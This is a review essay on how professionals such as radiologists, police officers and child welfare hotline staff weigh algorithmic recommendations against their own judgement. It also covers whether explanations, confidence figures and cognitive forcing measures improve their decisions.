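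Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. When the system gave no reason, trust averaged 5.26 for the expected place and 4.73 for the other. When it gave a reason, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Across all 294 responses, the estimated gap between the two places was about 0.38 points, and giving a reason made no statistically significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, but this link was only just significant.

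Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. This slightly overstates the result, because even the unexpected recommendations scored well above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The two groups that received no reason for the recommendation also differed in their general trust in technology. It was a little under 0.6 points higher in the group that saw the expected recommendation, about the same as the gap in trust in the recommendation itself. The researchers doubt that this difference in general trust affected the findings much, and suggest that the recommendations may have caused it. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether trusting the expected recommendation was a mistake. The researchers also acknowledge that it didn't reproduce the time pressure and teamwork of a real pursuit.

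Disagreement with a model can also make people doubt themselves. In *BiasEye* (2024), a study of a tool for screening applicants, participants strongly trusted machine-learning scores that were close to their own. When the gap was large, they tended to question their own scoring. One participant wondered why they had given an application 1 point when the model predicted about 5.

### How much is agreement worth?

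Suppose that a person decides yes-or-no cases, such as whether an insurance claim is fraudulent, and is right 80% of the time. A model is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to be wrong on the cases that mislead the person than on any others. Out of 100 cases, the results would be:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
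| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

The person and the model agree in 74 of the 100 cases and are right in 72 of those, or 97%, so agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right. In the 26 cases where they disagree, the model is right in 18, or about 69%. Someone who accepts the model's output only when they agree with it always ends up with their own answer, so they become more confident but their accuracy stays at 80%.

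Accepting every output would raise their accuracy to 90%. To do better, they would have to reject the model's output in some of the 8 cases in which they are right and it is wrong, without rejecting it in as many of the 18 in which it is right and they are wrong. Information the model lacks might help them do this, but a general feeling that the model is mistaken won't. The head of one predictive policing project told Veale that intelligence officers might know, for example, that the local authority had just changed all the locks in a building the model marked as a burglary risk.

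Agreement over many cases is also evidence about the model. A person who is usually right will agree more often with an accurate model than with a poor one. If the errors are independent, the person in the example could work out the model's accuracy, *m*. The person and the model should agree in a proportion 0.8*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*) of cases, so if they agree in 74%, *m* is 0.9. But this works only if people know how accurate they are. Someone who was right 80% of the time but believed it was 95% would calculate from the same 74% that the model was only 77% accurate, and would wrongly conclude that they were better off without it.

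People seem to use agreement in this way when they have nothing better. An experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) separately varied how often advisers agreed with participants and how often they were right. Without feedback on the correct answers, participants' reported trust followed agreement, not accuracy. With feedback after each question, both affected trust.

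*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomised experiments. When people had little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depended significantly on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This is a sensible test if their confidence is justified, because agreement is most informative where the person is nearly always right. It is much less informative about how the model performs on hard cases, where people need the most help.

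A model's errors are often not independent of the errors of the person judging it. A police modeller told Veale about a force with very few reports of human trafficking. After a tip-off, officers investigated car washes, and the model learned from the resulting cases and began to predict trafficking at car washes. An officer who had worked on those cases might well find the prediction convincing, but the officer's view and the prediction would be based on the same investigations.

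If all ten of the model's errors were among the person's twenty, the two would agree in 90 cases and be right in 80 of them, or 89% instead of 97%. They would disagree in the other ten, and the model would be right in all of them. So the more a model's mistakes overlap with its user's, the less agreement should reassure the user, and the more seriously they should take a disagreement.

People sometimes defer to a model instead of their own judgement. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals with the help of a model's recommendations. Participants trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks that people got right most of the time. Neither knowing a lot about machine learning nor being told that the system was unsure prevented this. The Dutch officers may have behaved differently partly because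 they had training and experience to weigh against a recommendation, while few people have practised estimating crowds.

### Openness without a competent audience

Kolkman concluded that publishing how a model works does little to help non-experts, who otherwise have to rely on intuition. He called transparency for them "at best problematic and at worst unattainable". Only a few of the experts he met felt they fully understood the model they worked with. A developer of UKTimes, an open-access energy model covering hundreds of technologies, said that only a few people could understand it. Documenting everything in minute detail did not necessarily help the rest see what was driving the results.

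Kemper and Kolkman argue that openness makes a model accountable only if the model has a critical audience, meaning people with the expertise, time and inclination to examine it and object. The 2050 Calculator lacked one. Such an audience is also hard to keep, because examining a model takes far longer than running it, and the developers may have changed it by the time somebody has finished. *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limitations of transparency and challenges the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it.

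Publishing a model is better than keeping it secret, because outside experts can't review a model they can't see. Veale noted that the British and Dutch prison systems published the weights in their models for predicting reoffending. A statistician can use these to see how much each factor counts. A prison officer may gain nothing from reading the weights, but could benefit if the statistician finds a fault and reports it.

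People who cannot check a model also find it hard to challenge the policies that depend on it. One of Kolkman's interviewees said that Dutch political parties tried to design policies that would do well in SAFFIER II, so they had to understand how the model represented those policies. The interviewee thought that parties with a good policy should ignore the model, but said that in practice a brilliant idea was no use if it performed badly in the model.

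### The case for a watchdog

In 2020 Kolkman proposed that a dedicated watchdog examine all algorithms used in government. He argued that environmental modellers had spent decades developing guidelines and ways to explain their models, but serious failures had still happened, so outside policing might be the only way to make algorithms more accountable. He conceded that this would be expensive and that companies might own the algorithms.

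Reviewing models is difficult for reasons besides cost and ownership. The US Congressional Budget Office was well placed to review Pensim2 because it used the same type of model, but Kemper and Kolkman point out that this also made it unlikely to ask whether that type was the right one. They also note that few people have the skills to review models, and a watchdog would need those people again whenever a model changed substantially. The FDA already struggles to keep up with the devices it has to review.

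Veale puts more weight on work inside organisations. Public servants had developed their own routines for questioning and correcting outputs, which an outsider who studied only the software would miss. Starting with what users need might therefore often achieve more than outside pressure alone. An organisation could do both, though watchdogs and government departments would probably compete for the same few experts.

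A watchdog's approval could also give non-experts another reason not to question a model, as the "open-source" label on the 2050 Calculator did. The watchdog would help them more by publishing comparisons like Cor's every year, showing what each model had predicted and what happened. An official could use these without knowing how the model worked.

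## What do professionals do when an output contradicts their own judgement?

Radiologists at a large US teaching hospital disagreed with their AI tools more often than they agreed with them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 of these radiologists over ten months in 2019 for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. The radiologists worked in three departments, one each for detecting lung cancer on CT scans, detecting breast cancer on mammograms and estimating children's bone age from hand X-rays. The researchers watched them work for more than 500 hours, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

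Each department had its own tool, which used neural networks and gave no reasons for its results. Published studies rated all three tools roughly equal to radiologists but didn't establish how accurate the tools were at this hospital. Radiologists had to reach their own view before looking at the tool's result. When the two differed, the radiologists often became less sure of the diagnosis. They could ask a colleague to explain a different opinion, but the tool gave them only a mark or a number. The tool also produced a result for every patient, whereas radiologists consulted colleagues only when they were in real doubt.

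All three departments had this problem, but only the lung specialists regularly changed their diagnoses because of the tool.

### How lung specialists examined a disputed mark

A CT scan shows the chest as a series of thin slices. A nodule, which may be cancer, appears as a small white spot, but so do many normal blood vessels and bits of bone, and one scan can contain hundreds of these spots. Radiologists scrolled through the slices several times looking for nodules, and worried about missing one behind a rib. Then they clicked an icon, and the tool circled each place it classified as a nodule. Most disagreements were over places the tool had circled but the radiologist had not identified as nodules.

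To settle a disagreement, the radiologist would:

1. zoom in on the circled area and look at its size, shape and density
2. scroll through the neighbouring slices, since a blood vessel continues from one to the next while a nodule stops abruptly
3. change the contrast to bring out differences between types of tissue
4. open any earlier scans to see whether the spot was new or had grown
5. accept or reject the circle, and change the diagnosis if necessary.

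The tool circled three places that one radiologist, Dr T, had not flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Dr F quickly rejected two circles after recognising pieces of normal bone that can look like nodules. When the tool failed to load for Dr V, she messaged a technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. She eventually wrote her report without it, reluctantly.

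The radiologists used these checks to decide whether there was a nodule at the spot the tool had circled. The checks did not reveal why the tool had circled it, but they could answer their question without understanding the tool. The circle showed the radiologists exactly where to look, and the scan contained detail there that they had not used the first time. An earlier scan was especially useful because they could compare the spot over time. If a three-millimetre nodule had been the same size five years before, the radiologist could be fairly confident that it was harmless.

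### Breast and bone age specialists

Each breast specialist assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool tended to mark places they had not flagged. They usually glanced at these marks and dismissed them, often as scars or harmless calcium deposits. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They also gave little weight to the absence of a mark, and would still go ahead with a biopsy if an unmarked spot worried them. But some valued the tool for very dense breast tissue, where it detected tiny calcium deposits better than they could.

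The radiologists had often done the important checking before these second looks, which Lebovitz and colleagues describe as perfunctory. One dismissed a mark because she had seen the same mass on a mammogram from a couple of years earlier, and she had little to gain from comparing the images again.

Bone age helps doctors decide whether to give growth hormone to a child who is developing late. Radiologists estimated it by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that had one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave its estimates in years and months, which baffled radiologists who worked in whole years. The radiologists and the tool roughly agreed in about a third of cases. Once, Dr D put a boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool's estimate was close to ten. She checked the X-ray and the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her original estimate.

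In published tests, the same tool had matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95% of the time. Both figures could be right, because a difference of a year doesn't always move a child from one category to the other. Some of the disagreements that troubled these radiologists may therefore not have affected treatment.

### Why did only one department use its tool?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three explanations: how much time the radiologists had, what other evidence they could examine, and whether the tool seemed to reduce their uncertainty. The researchers could not test these separately because the departments differed in all three ways.

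| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Heavy workload, but radiologists made time for checks | Under three minutes per patient | Seven or eight cases a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Evidence to check against | Thin slices, contrast settings, earlier scans | Eight images, earlier mammograms, medical records, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and a textbook |
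| What the tool seemed to add | Nodules they had missed | Little, except in dense tissue | A precise age they could not interpret |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Examined the spot and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the mark and dismissed it | Looked again and kept their estimate |

Lack of time is a good explanation for the breast specialists' response but a weaker one for the bone age department's, because Dr D took the time to look again and it didn't help. Lack of evidence could explain the bone age department's response, but the breast specialists had plenty of evidence and still dismissed most marks.

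How useful the tool seemed could explain what people did in all three departments, but that impression may partly result from how they used the tool. Dr V kept checking the circles because occasionally one turned out to be a real nodule. Someone who dismisses most marks has fewer chances to find one. The breast specialists had years of experience with their tool, but they had not investigated many of its marks.

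The type of uncertainty probably mattered too. Lung specialists worried most about missing a nodule, and a circle on the scan helps with that. Breast specialists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer than to find it, and an unexplained mark doesn't help much with that decision. This is still a guess based on three departments. A hospital could test part of it by giving some breast specialists more time per patient and seeing whether they investigated more marks.

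The breast and bone age specialists mostly ignored their tools, so the diagnoses were almost entirely their own. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that human review is close to automation when professionals do not engage with an output. That is true of someone who accepts every output without thinking, but not of these specialists. The hospital was paying for tools that took up their time and rarely changed the result.

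The researchers couldn't determine whose final diagnoses were better because they did not have patients' long-term outcomes. In one case, a radiologist asked a woman to return for more images because of a spot the tool had not marked. A colleague then judged the spot benign. Following the tool would have spared her a second visit, but doing the same with other women might have led to missed cancers. The lung specialists became more confident after checking the circles, but nobody measured whether they also became more accurate.

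### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

Researchers can tell whether professionals reject the right outputs only if they know which outputs were wrong. A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them such cases. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gave each report to its child abuse and neglect hotline a score from 1 to 20. A high score meant the child was more likely to be taken into care or reported again. Staff considered the score, the call and the family's records when deciding whether to order an investigation. If the score for the predicted risk of being taken into care reached 18, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

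The county later discovered that its database had wrongly returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, so staff had seen some incorrect scores, though most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions up to December 2017.

Staff were clearly using the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score meant staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject them, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

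However, staff did not rely on the displayed score alone. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that belonged in the highest-risk group whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of care was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were much less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these reports about as often as reports with correct scores. When the tool wrongly put a report in the group that needed a supervisor's approval to reject, staff investigated it 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports in that group. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a lower score does not prove that a child is safe.

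The outcomes of investigations suggest that staff were right about many of the scores that were too low. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, caseworkers accepted for services more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families that staff turned away.

To explain why staff did better when scores were too low, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could still open the family's correct records, and that many had learned to read such records before the tool existed. Even when the fault turned a long history into a zero in the model, staff could read the history itself. A score that is too high is probably harder to spot, because staff have to satisfy themselves that a risk is absent.

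Staff did not know about the fault and may have judged those reports as they would have without a score, so it may be too generous to say they "caught" the errors. Their judgement protected children, but the county still didn't learn from this that its system was broken. If somebody had regularly compared low scores with the cases staff investigated anyway, they might have noticed the missing histories sooner.

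### Information that the model did not have

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine of the hotline's call screeners and four supervisors when the tool had been in use for about five years. At least four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. Staff said they overrode a score mainly because of what the caller had told them and what they knew about the family.

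In one case, the score was high, apparently because the calculation included the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller had made worrying allegations about a relative who was visiting. The model had no information about the visit, and staff decided to investigate.

Screeners based other overrides on what they believed about people's motives. Repeated reports about a family tend to raise the score, but some screeners believed that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. This is much harder to verify than whether a father is in jail. A parent in a custody dispute has a motive to make false reports, but may also be the first person to notice that a child is being harmed. Kawakami and colleagues didn't follow up these cases, so they couldn't tell which overrides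 were correct.

The staff knew much less about the model than about the families. The county deliberately told them little about how it worked, because they might manipulate the information they entered to get the score they wanted. So the staff experimented by betting informally on scores and sometimes running a case with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

Some of their theories were right, such as that previous reports raised the score. But they also believed that adding people to a case always raised it, when a larger number of children lowered it. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then saw a score go up after new allegations were added to the case. Anyone who overrides a score because of a mistaken theory like this may be throwing away useful information. The screener who knew that the father was in jail needed to understand only that the model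 counted his records towards the score.

Staff sometimes disagreed with the score because it predicted what would happen over the next two years, while they cared most about whether the child was safe now. A teenager reported for missing school might have a high long-term risk but be in no immediate danger. In that case, the prediction could be accurate and the decision not to investigate could also be reasonable. However, some staff said they went along with high scores against their own judgement because managers monitored overrides.

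Overrides can also affect fairness. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that staff decisions showed smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores. One worker, for instance, thought that a prison sentence from ten years ago had no bearing on a child's situation today. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that racial disparities changed little after the tool's launch, but this doesn't contradict GroupLens' finding, because they compared staff decisions before and after the launch rather than with the tool's scores.

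### How much weight do experts give a prediction?

Professionals who have useful information of their own must decide how far a model should change their minds. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured this in an experiment with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each possible abnormality was present, sometimes with access to an AI model's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some read the same X-rays with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how it changed their estimates.

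The AI was a research model from 2019 that used only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. On this measure the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

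When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. A history can show that a patient with a cloudy patch on the lung has had a persistent cough, which makes pneumonia more likely.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its estimate was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced accuracy among those who would otherwise have confidently ruled the abnormality out.

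Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as separate evidence even though it came from the same X-ray. The model of their behaviour that fitted best was:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. "AI evidence" is the factor by which the AI's estimate, taken alone, should multiply the odds. If the AI and the radiologist had separate evidence, both weights should be 1.

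Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI provides separate evidence that should multiply the odds by eight. The correct odds are then 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. A radiologist using the average weights from the experiment would estimate only 34%.

The other mistake is double counting. Suppose one patient in ten has the abnormality, and the radiologist and the AI both estimate a 30% chance because of the same faint shadow. The AI has added no information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence will become more concerned, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the average weights, their estimate would rise to about 40%.

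Double counting evidence helps to explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, though a correct calculation would have lowered them on average. Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused this by itself, since that only makes good advice less useful. So telling radiologists to trust the AI more may not help. They would make better use of new evidence but also give more weight to evidence they had already counted.

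Distrust doesn't seem to be the main reason participants gave the AI little weight, because only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Results also varied a lot from person to person, and 48% of radiologists did better with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin which found that people with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

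The experiment has limits. The radiologists were reading old cases, so their decisions could not affect a patient, and the five specialists may sometimes have been wrong. The main results still held under several other definitions of a correct answer. The form of the output may also have mattered. The lung specialists in the hospital study saw a circle around a spot they could examine, while the radiologists in the experiment saw a probability for the whole X-ray, which didn't show them where to look.

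Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given these mistakes, most cases are best left to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to the two together. Letting the AI decide alone would raise legal and regulatory problems. A hospital could start with the smaller step of hiding the AI's estimate when it is uncertain, though radiologists would soon work out what a missing estimate meant.

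## Do explanations help people who did not build the model?

The tools in the radiology departments gave no reasons for their results, and the law rarely requires reasons for a single output. Researchers in explainable AI have tested many ways of providing them. On average, people who see an explanation make only slightly better decisions than people who see the output alone, and some explanations mainly make people more willing to accept whatever the model produces. Explanations seem to work best when people can use them to check the output quickly and later find out whether it was right.

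### What a user might see

Suppose that a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. Along with the rating, the loan officer might see any of these:

| Kind of display | Example |
|---|---|
| Factors | "Raised the risk: two missed payments, new job. Lowered it: low rent." |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier borrowers with similar incomes and debts, all of whom defaulted |
| Counterfactual | "With no missed payments, the rating would be medium." |
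| Confidence | "The model is 71% confident in this rating." |
| Strengths and weaknesses | "Right for 80% of all applicants, but only 62% of self-employed ones." |
| Colleagues' decisions | "Priya overrode a high rating for this customer in March because the missed payments were the bank's error." |

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) reports that the most common explanations in decision-support tools are factors, similar cases and counterfactuals. To find the factors behind a complex model's output, software can run a kind of sensitivity analysis on inputs such as the number of missed payments. This tells a loan officer that missed payments raised the applicant's risk rating, but not whether they make this applicant likely to default.

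A confidence figure or a list of weaknesses instead helps people judge how likely the model is to be wrong. Colleagues' decisions can show what other people thought the output justified. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposed displaying these decisions, with the example of a salesperson who sees a recommended price together with what colleagues did with earlier recommendations, and why. The proposal draws on an older idea, "social transparency", which came from research on how people work together online (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, 2025). Such a display could pass on useful knowledge, such as the bank's error, but it could also spread a colleague's mistake. Most experiments have tested the other kinds of explanation.

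### Small gains on average

Haag's meta-analysis combined results from 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between set options. In comparisons involving 4,589 participants, people who had a model's output and an explanation did better than people who had no help. Much of that benefit could come from the output itself, because adding an explanation to the output brought only a small further gain in comparisons involving 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

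A stricter test is whether a person and a model together do better than the better of the two alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies found that, on average, they do worse. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed those studies to see whether feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answer after each case, made a difference.

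Feedback seemed to matter a lot when participants also saw explanations. With explanations but no feedback, the person and the model together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no real gain. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

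One likely reason is that someone who never learns the outcome can judge only whether an explanation sounds sensible. A loan officer who learns the outcomes might notice that the model is usually wrong when it relies heavily on a recent change of job. But the evidence that feedback causes the difference is weak, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback and none randomly varied whether participants received it.

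Berger and colleagues also think the usual experiments understate how well people could do. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, while an employee may use the same model for years. The objection is fair, but years of use don't guarantee feedback. Staff at the child welfare hotline never learned what an investigation would have found in the families they turned away. An organisation that pays for explanations should probably also send staff a regular list of past outputs and what happened afterwards.

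### Better decisions or more agreement?

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation for it. The share of participants' answers that were correct was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so participants could probably have done much better by accepting its answers.

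This problem is more pressing now that language models can write a fluent reason for almost any prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with explanations of varying persuasiveness. Participants who saw only the predictions followed correct ones more often than wrong ones. Those who also saw explanations followed more predictions overall, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones, and they were no more accurate on average.

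Other explanations do help, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which re-analyses two earlier experiments, suggests why. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They did little for people deciding whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, because they added hardly anything to what people could work out by reading it. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed.

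The effort of checking matters too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the output took less effort than doing the task alone. The circles on the lung scans gave no reasons, but they made checking easier because a radiologist could examine one spot much faster than the whole scan. A list of factors could also make checking easier for a child welfare screener. The screener who knew that the father was in jail would have seen the problem in seconds if the list had included his record. But even with a picture of which bones had most influenced a bone age estimate, Dr D would still have had to compare the hand with the textbook.

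Too much detail can make errors harder to notice. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), as summarised by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

### Showing how likely the model is to be wrong

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared a confidence figure with a statement of the model's strengths and weaknesses. They asked 272 people in the US to judge whether Californians described in a table earned more than $80,000 a year. One group had no help. The others saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time, and the researchers varied what else they saw:

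- nothing more
- an explanation, before they started, that the model was 80% accurate
- the model's confidence in each prediction
- the "AI's accuracy for similar individuals", along with its overall accuracy.

The researchers produced the figure for similar individuals by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first one went wrong. A decision tree sorts people into groups using simple questions, for instance about their age or job. The researchers then counted how often the original model had been right in each group. A bank could make a rougher version in a spreadsheet by choosing the groups itself and counting past errors in each.

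Participants did better when they had any information about the model's performance. Both the confidence figure and the accuracy for similar people helped them tell when to trust a prediction, and the accuracy figure helped slightly more. The researchers made the test harder by choosing cases where the figure was misleadingly high for half of the wrong predictions. However, participants learned the correct answer after every decision, which rarely happens in many jobs, and they were judging incomes rather than doing work they had trained for.

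Professionals had more trouble in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), in which nurses and shift planners tried a tool that forecast staff absences and patients' care needs over the next 30 days. The tool showed uncertainty as 95% prediction intervals. If it forecast a need for six nurses, with an interval from four to eight, the true number should fall in that range about 95 times out of 100. Participants often misread the intervals, and seeing them lowered participants' confidence in their decisions. Planners should be less confident when a forecast is uncertain, but not because they misread the interval.

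A model's uncertainty may be easier to use when it is given as a count. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 out of 10 cases like this". The income experiment gave much the same information, the model's accuracy for similar people, but expressed it as a percentage.

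The scheduling tool also gave a short reason for each change it suggested to the rota, such as "reduction of overstaffing" for giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift. Participants liked these reasons, but the reasons had no significant effect on whether they accepted the advice or how confident they felt. People's liking for explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations affect their decisions.

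Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment double counted evidence. Even a confidence figure that everyone understands would not stop this, because a figure of 71% doesn't show whether the model's output reflects something the radiologist missed.

### Thinking before seeing the output

Some designers try to prevent automation bias by making people think before they see or accept an output. These "cognitive forcing" measures might require users to record their own judgement before seeing the output, or might withhold some information from them. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and deliberate pauses serve a similar purpose. *AI Watchdog* describes these measures as more reliable than explanations at reducing automation bias in one-off decisions.

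Cognitive forcing functions have drawbacks, though. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. The functions also don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment on judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of the three forcing functions tested reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need such measures most.

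Answering first can also make people cling to a wrong answer. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. For each extra point of confidence in that answer, the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower. Their accuracy stayed far below the AI's, though keeping an answer is sensible when confidence in it is justified. The breast and bone age specialists, who mostly ignored their tools, also had to answer first.

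Forcing people to think first therefore makes most sense when they are good at the task and the model makes errors they can catch. It is less useful when the model is much more accurate than they are. It also takes time, which the breast specialists did not have.

### Why did fashion staff overrule the model they understood?

In a field experiment by DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), employees at a large fashion company were more likely to overrule a model they could interpret than one they could not. The employees, called allocators, decided how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

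For half of these decisions, allocators received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data as well as information such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could understand how the formula produced its recommendations, but not how the model did.

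When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations and made better decisions with it. The model's better performance does not fully explain this. Where the model and the formula performed about equally well, overruling the formula led to stores running out of stock more often, selling fewer items and earning less. Brown gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

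DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them decision-makers, and proposed two explanations. In one, which they call "overconfident troubleshooting", allocators who got a surprising recommendation from the formula made up a story about how the sales figures had led to it, then corrected the supposed mistake. For example, an allocator might decide that a snowy week had lowered the average and send extra handbags. Sander's team did something similar with the property forecast.

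Their other explanation is "social proofing". Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and they took this as a reason to accept it because they couldn't question its reasoning themselves.

This result is not a good reason for companies to hide how their models work. The two models differed in their data and complexity as well as in how easy they were to interpret, and the researchers attribute the result partly to colleagues' involvement. Allocators might have accepted the formula too if their colleagues had helped to design it. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a company adds an explanation to a complex model.

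Accepting more recommendations helped Tapestry because the recommendations were good. If a data fault had corrupted them, as happened to the scores in Allegheny County, allocators who didn't question the model could have sent the wrong stock to many stores.

At Zara, another fashion company, managers who used a tool to help set prices became more likely to follow it after the company changed its dashboards. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, the new dashboards gave managers feedback on the revenue they had earned and made it easier to interpret, and those who had overridden the tool most often then followed it more. This is consistent with the Tapestry result, because Zara's managers learned about the results of their decisions, not how the model worked. Tapestry could have done something similar by recording every override and showing allocators how often their corrections had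 outperformed the formula.

### Should different readers get different explanations?

Many researchers argue that no single explanation can suit everyone. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) distinguishes six roles a person can have: creating a system, operating it, making decisions with it, examining it, being subject to its decisions or having their data in it. At Duke, the nurse operated Sepsis Watch and needed enough detail to answer questions from the physician, who made the decisions.

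*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that such labels are too crude. It proposes describing people by their goals and their knowledge, including knowledge of machine learning, the subject and the setting. This seems an improvement, because one loan officer may have 20 years' experience of small businesses and no knowledge of statistics, while another has a statistics degree and started last month.

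People with different backgrounds can also read the same explanation differently. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues had people with and without a background in AI watch robots carry out a task. One robot gave reasons for its moves in plain language, another only stated what it was doing, and another displayed only the numbers it used to rank its options. Both groups put too much faith in the numbers. Those with an AI background tended to assume they could work out from the numbers how the robot made its decisions, while the others tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence. So numbers that explain very little can still reassure people, even those trained in AI.

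Rajiv (2023), in *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm*, interviewed 16 managers, data scientists and subject experts at two Dutch public agencies and concluded that each group needed its own kind of explanation. But many of the agencies' AI systems never came into wider use, and some of the obstacles were organisational problems that explaining an algorithm could not solve.

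This evidence for tailoring explanations is weaker than it might seem. Interviews can establish what people ask for, and the robot study measured what people thought of the explanations, but neither shows that physicians make better decisions with explanations designed for them. Haag found no significant effect of explanation type, but this doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring. If lists of factors helped experienced staff and misled new ones, the two effects could cancel in the average.

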